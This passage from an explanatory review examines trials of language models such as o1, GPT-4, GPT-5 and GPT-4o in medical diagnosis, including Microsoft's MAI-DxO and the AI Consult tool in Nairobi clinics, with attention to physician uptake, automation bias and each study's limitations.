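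Panthagani's more important objection is that the task doesn't match an emergency physician's first job, which is to find out whether a patient has something that could kill them. A physician limited to listing five possible causes of chest pain would favour a heart attack over heartburn, even though heartburn is more common. If the patient turned out to have heartburn, the physician could lose points for being properly careful. Adding emergency physicians to the experiment would not have solved this problem without a different measure, such as how often each test-taker missed a deadly condition. The study's closest measure is its count of cannot-miss diagnoses in the Healer cases, on which o1-preview showed no significant gain.

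The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept. They acknowledge that emergency physicians spend much of their effort deciding who needs care first, what to do immediately and where to send the patient next, and o1 did none of this. The model also received only text, so it could not look at a scan or hear how distressed a patient was, and the emergency team had already examined the patients and chosen the tests. The results do not necessarily apply to surgery, other specialties or other hospitals. Wei Xing, another of the experts quoted by the Science Media Centre, criticised the lack of any analysis of which patients the model got wrong. Its errors might be concentrated among older people or those who don't speak English, for example, and 76 patients would be too few to show this reliably.

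In an interview with Narang (2026) in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Adam Rodman, a senior author of the study, said that the models' diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data, not just on vignettes, but that this doesn't mean introducing them would improve care.

### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided what information o1 received. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which can run on various language models, including OpenAI's o3, has to request each finding and test. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a preprint co-written by Eric Horvitz, who also co-wrote the o1 study. They turned 304 conference cases into step-by-step encounters. Each starts with a short summary, and a second model reveals further details only on request, while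 the researchers add up the cost of the tests. In the preprint, the system was compared with 21 generalists who could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, as The Stack reported in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The peer-reviewed version, which *Science* published on 22 October 2026, also included physicians who could use textbooks and the web. MAI-DxO solved 83% of the cases, compared with 36% for those physicians and 22% for physicians without references, according to 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네*. On a separate set of emergency cases, it solved 80% and the physicians 47%. Allowing references made the comparison fairer, but the encounters were simulations, and the physicians were still generalists diagnosing rare diseases that a hospital would normally refer to specialists. Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth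 Israel Deaconess and compare its recommendations with those of physicians there, as Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reported.

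## Trials of other ways for physicians and models to work together, 2025 and 2026

In the 2024 diagnostic trial, physicians using GPT-4 scored well below the model alone. They may have prompted it poorly, or their uptake may have been low, uptake being how often physicians with a wrong answer adopt a correct suggestion. Anchoring, the tendency to stick with the first answer one has seen or given, could lower uptake when physicians commit to an answer before consulting the model. Automation bias is the opposite risk, in which physicians accept wrong advice because a machine gave it. Several later trials changed how physicians received the model's advice and provide some evidence on each explanation.

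### A model prompted to compare answers

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to remove the need for skilful prompting. They wrote a long prompt instructing GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its conclusions with the physician's, list the agreements and disagreements, and comment on each diagnosis. Physicians only had to paste in the text, and could then discuss the case with the model.

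The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 with 70 physicians, 39 of them residents. The time limit, the six vignettes and the scoring rubric were the same as in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each small session of physicians to one of two orders:

- **Model first (27 physicians).** The physician pasted in the case, read GPT-4's five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, and then answered.
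- **Model second (43 physicians).** The physician answered with conventional resources, pasted the case and those answers into GPT-4, read its response, and then kept or revised the answers.

Physicians averaged 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% when they used only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone had a mean score of 87% and a median of about 90%, which was not significantly better than either group of physicians who used the model.

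The trial had no group working without the model, so the 75% comes from the model-second physicians' own first answers. Their gain of 6.8 points (95% interval 4.0 to 9.6) is a before-and-after comparison, and some of it may have come from looking at the case again. They also knew they could revise their answers later, which could have made them less careful at first, although 75% is close to what physicians with conventional resources scored in 2024. A second look can't explain the model-first group's lead of 9.9 points (4.7 to 15), because that compares different physicians.

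Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement, since GPT-4 alone did about as well as it had in 2024. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving a third group ordinary ChatGPT. Their physicians were also more used to chatbots. By the researchers' count, 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The 2024 result was also imprecise enough to be compatible with a gain of 6.8 points.

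Whether physicians consulted GPT-4 first or second made no clear difference to the total score. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, the model-first group did 8.9% better (1.1 to 16). In the model-second group, scores on these parts rose in 52 of 146 cases after physicians consulted GPT-4 and fell in 12 (8%). The advice therefore sometimes led physicians to a worse answer, though most of the falls were a single point.

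Going second also affected GPT-4. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but those answers were already in the chat. In a sample of 29 cases from each order, covering two vignettes, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it went second and 3% when it went first. The sample is small, but the difference is large. A second opinion that repeats the first is of little use to a physician who is wrong, and may be falsely reassuring. Software could prevent this by getting the model's analysis before showing it the physician's answers.

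### GPT-5 and difficult kidney cases

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used fixed suggestions from GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, so physicians could not influence what it proposed. The 97 participants, mostly French kidney specialists, each completed up to ten complex cases. Fifty-three physicians answered each case, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise their answer. The other 44 answered without a model or any other resource. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the physician's top three.

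| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Physicians without GPT-5 | 37.2% |
| GPT-5 group, before the suggestion | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 group, after the suggestion | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

Physicians clearly did better with GPT-5 but still finished almost 20 points below it, mainly because they often didn't adopt its correct suggestions. In 178 instances, a physician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Physicians corrected 85 of these answers (48%) and left 93 wrong. Weak prompting can't explain the 93 errors, because the right diagnosis was on the screen and nobody had to write a prompt. If physicians had adopted all 178 suggestions and kept their own right answers, they would have been correct roughly 90% of the time.

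Random assignment should have made the groups about equally accurate before any advice, yet the GPT-5 group started 12 points behind, at 25.4%. It may have been weaker by chance, since it had more residents and a median of 10 years' experience, against 15 in the other group. In that case, the 20-point difference between the groups' final answers understates GPT-5's benefit. Or physicians who knew a suggestion was coming may have put less effort into their first answers. The rise from 25.4% to 57.5% would then overstate the benefit, and some of the 85 corrected mistakes would be ones those physicians would not normally have made. The difference between the groups is the safer estimate, though it doesn't show how GPT-5 compares with UpToDate or Google.

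One of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The 69 appear to include answers where GPT-5 was also right, so the trial shows little about how often physicians resist bad advice.

Bentegeac and colleagues connect the missed corrections with an interview study by Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026), in which physicians tended to judge a chatbot's answers by their own reasoning. The study's title quotes one physician who "double checked it with my own knowledge". This is a sensible way to catch a model's mistakes, but it works badly when the physician lacks the relevant knowledge.

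### Trained physicians and wrong advice

Training might help physicians judge which suggestions to accept. In a trial published in *Nature Health* in 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues studied physicians in Pakistan who had all been trained in the use and limitations of language models. The preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, reports results for the 58 who finished. Those with access to a model averaged 71.4% on up to six vignettes, and those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2), far larger than in the American trials. Even so, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

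Everyone had received the training, so the trial can't show how much it contributed to the gain. The physicians without a model also scored well below their American counterparts, which left more room for improvement. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a trial with 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, also found that access to GPT-4o improved performance on vignettes.

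The Pakistani group also tested the effect of wrong advice, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose to consult GPT-4o on six vignettes. For one group of participants, the researchers inserted serious errors into GPT-4o's suggestions on three of the vignettes. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, and the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial had no untrained group. The training may still have reduced the harm, although it did not prevent it.

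A drop in scores does not show how many of the mistakes physicians would have made anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) estimated this. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient while a system built on GPT-4o followed the conversation and suggested diagnoses. In a random selection of consultations, the system produced suggestions but did not display them. When its suggestion was wrong, physicians made the same mistake 38.8% of the time without seeing it and 55.8% of the time when it was visible. Much of the apparent automation bias therefore came from cases that misled both physicians and the model. The 17-point difference could be due to chance.

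Overall, the system raised the share of consultations in which the physician's top three diagnoses included the correct one from 62.3% to 74.6%. The result is useful evidence because the physicians had to gather the information themselves. But they could not look anything up in either condition, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the system.

### Real visits in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested GPT-4o with real patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called AI Consult that checks the patient's record as the clinician fills it in, so the clinician doesn't have to write a prompt or decide when to ask for help. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. Clinicians have to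 acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

The users were clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, so the results may not apply to physicians. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of them in each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with AI Consult, first during a month when clinicians were getting used to it and then after Penda began actively encouraging its use.

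| Type of error | First month (95% interval) | Main period (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Penda measured uptake by counting visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. For clinicians without the tool, it ran the model in the background and recorded the alerts they would have seen. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help them and told each clinician how they ranked. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Korom and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to this campaign,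 though engineers had also made the tool faster and more reliable.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of the benefit. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the written records, so if AI Consult prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, the care could have looked better than it was. Raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the other patients said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

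*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed this with a randomised trial of patient outcomes at Penda's 16 clinics, funded by the Gates Foundation. The trial measured treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% of the 4,654 others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

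Uptake was again a problem. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these encounters, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's decision on whether to follow it was unjustified in 71.6%. This time clinicians had no extra incentives to use the tool, which is probably closer to conditions in most clinics.

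Following more of a model's advice helps only if clinicians choose the right advice to follow. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two Nigerian clinics draft a plan for each patient and then revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician on site assessed the same patients. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, but they followed advice that matched the physician's decisions only slightly more often than advice that didn't. On average, their diagnoses came no closer to the physician's.

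### Checking, dividing the work, or leaving the model to it

A physician who checks every answer can reject unsafe advice, but checking improves decisions only if the physician can tell good advice from bad. The experts in Nairobi considered 42 of the 1,000 red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and a clinician had the chance to reject each one. However, the kidney specialists passed over about half of the correct suggestions they needed, and the Nigerian health workers could barely distinguish good advice from bad.

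Sánchez hypothesizes that checking a program's diagnosis is hard because it takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a radiologist can quickly inspect a spot that a program has marked on a scan. But wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists too. In an experiment with 27 radiologists that Sánchez describes, the most experienced readers classified 82% of mammograms correctly, but only 45.5% when a supposed AI system gave them a wrong suggestion. The experiment included far more errors than a real system would make, but requiring a physician's approval is still a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

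Rajpurkar and Topol argued in 2025 for dividing tasks between physician and model. A physician might question and examine the patient, then leave the list of possible diagnoses to the model. This seems to suit their strengths, since the models have done best on cases where someone else had already gathered the facts. The Spanish simulation came close to this arrangement and had encouraging results, but its physicians still chose the final diagnoses. Physicians also made the final choice in the trial by Everett and colleagues, which tested the order of the work more than its division. With AI Consult, the clinician runs the visit and the model checks for mistakes. This reduced errors in the records but has not yet clearly helped patients.

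Physicians could also lose some of their skill by dividing the work with AI. Sánchez cites a Polish study in which endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so other changes may explain the drop. In Nairobi, by contrast, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, which suggests they were learning from it. They may also have been learning what to write to avoid an alert.

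Others would let the model handle some tasks alone. The trade magazine Medical Economics reported on a 2025 review of 52 studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. It also described research finding that highly trained experts are the most prone to algorithm aversion, a tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that the program is more accurate. The kidney and Pakistani trials fit this argument, because accuracy fell once physicians decided what to do with the model's answers. If physicians reject more good advice than bad, removing them would raise accuracy.

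That is probably true already on a test with prepared cases. That doesn't mean it is true in a clinic, where a model would also have to take the history, notice what was missing and recognise when a patient needed urgent help. The precedent for a system working alone is much narrower than open-ended diagnosis. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, also cited by Sánchez, a system screened for retinopathy, a form of eye damage, without a specialist reviewing the results. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease. Screening for one known condition is a more plausible start, because researchers can measure both missed cases and false alarms before anyone relies on the system. A clinician made every final decision in the Nairobi studies, so they can't show how patients would have fared with GPT-4o alone.
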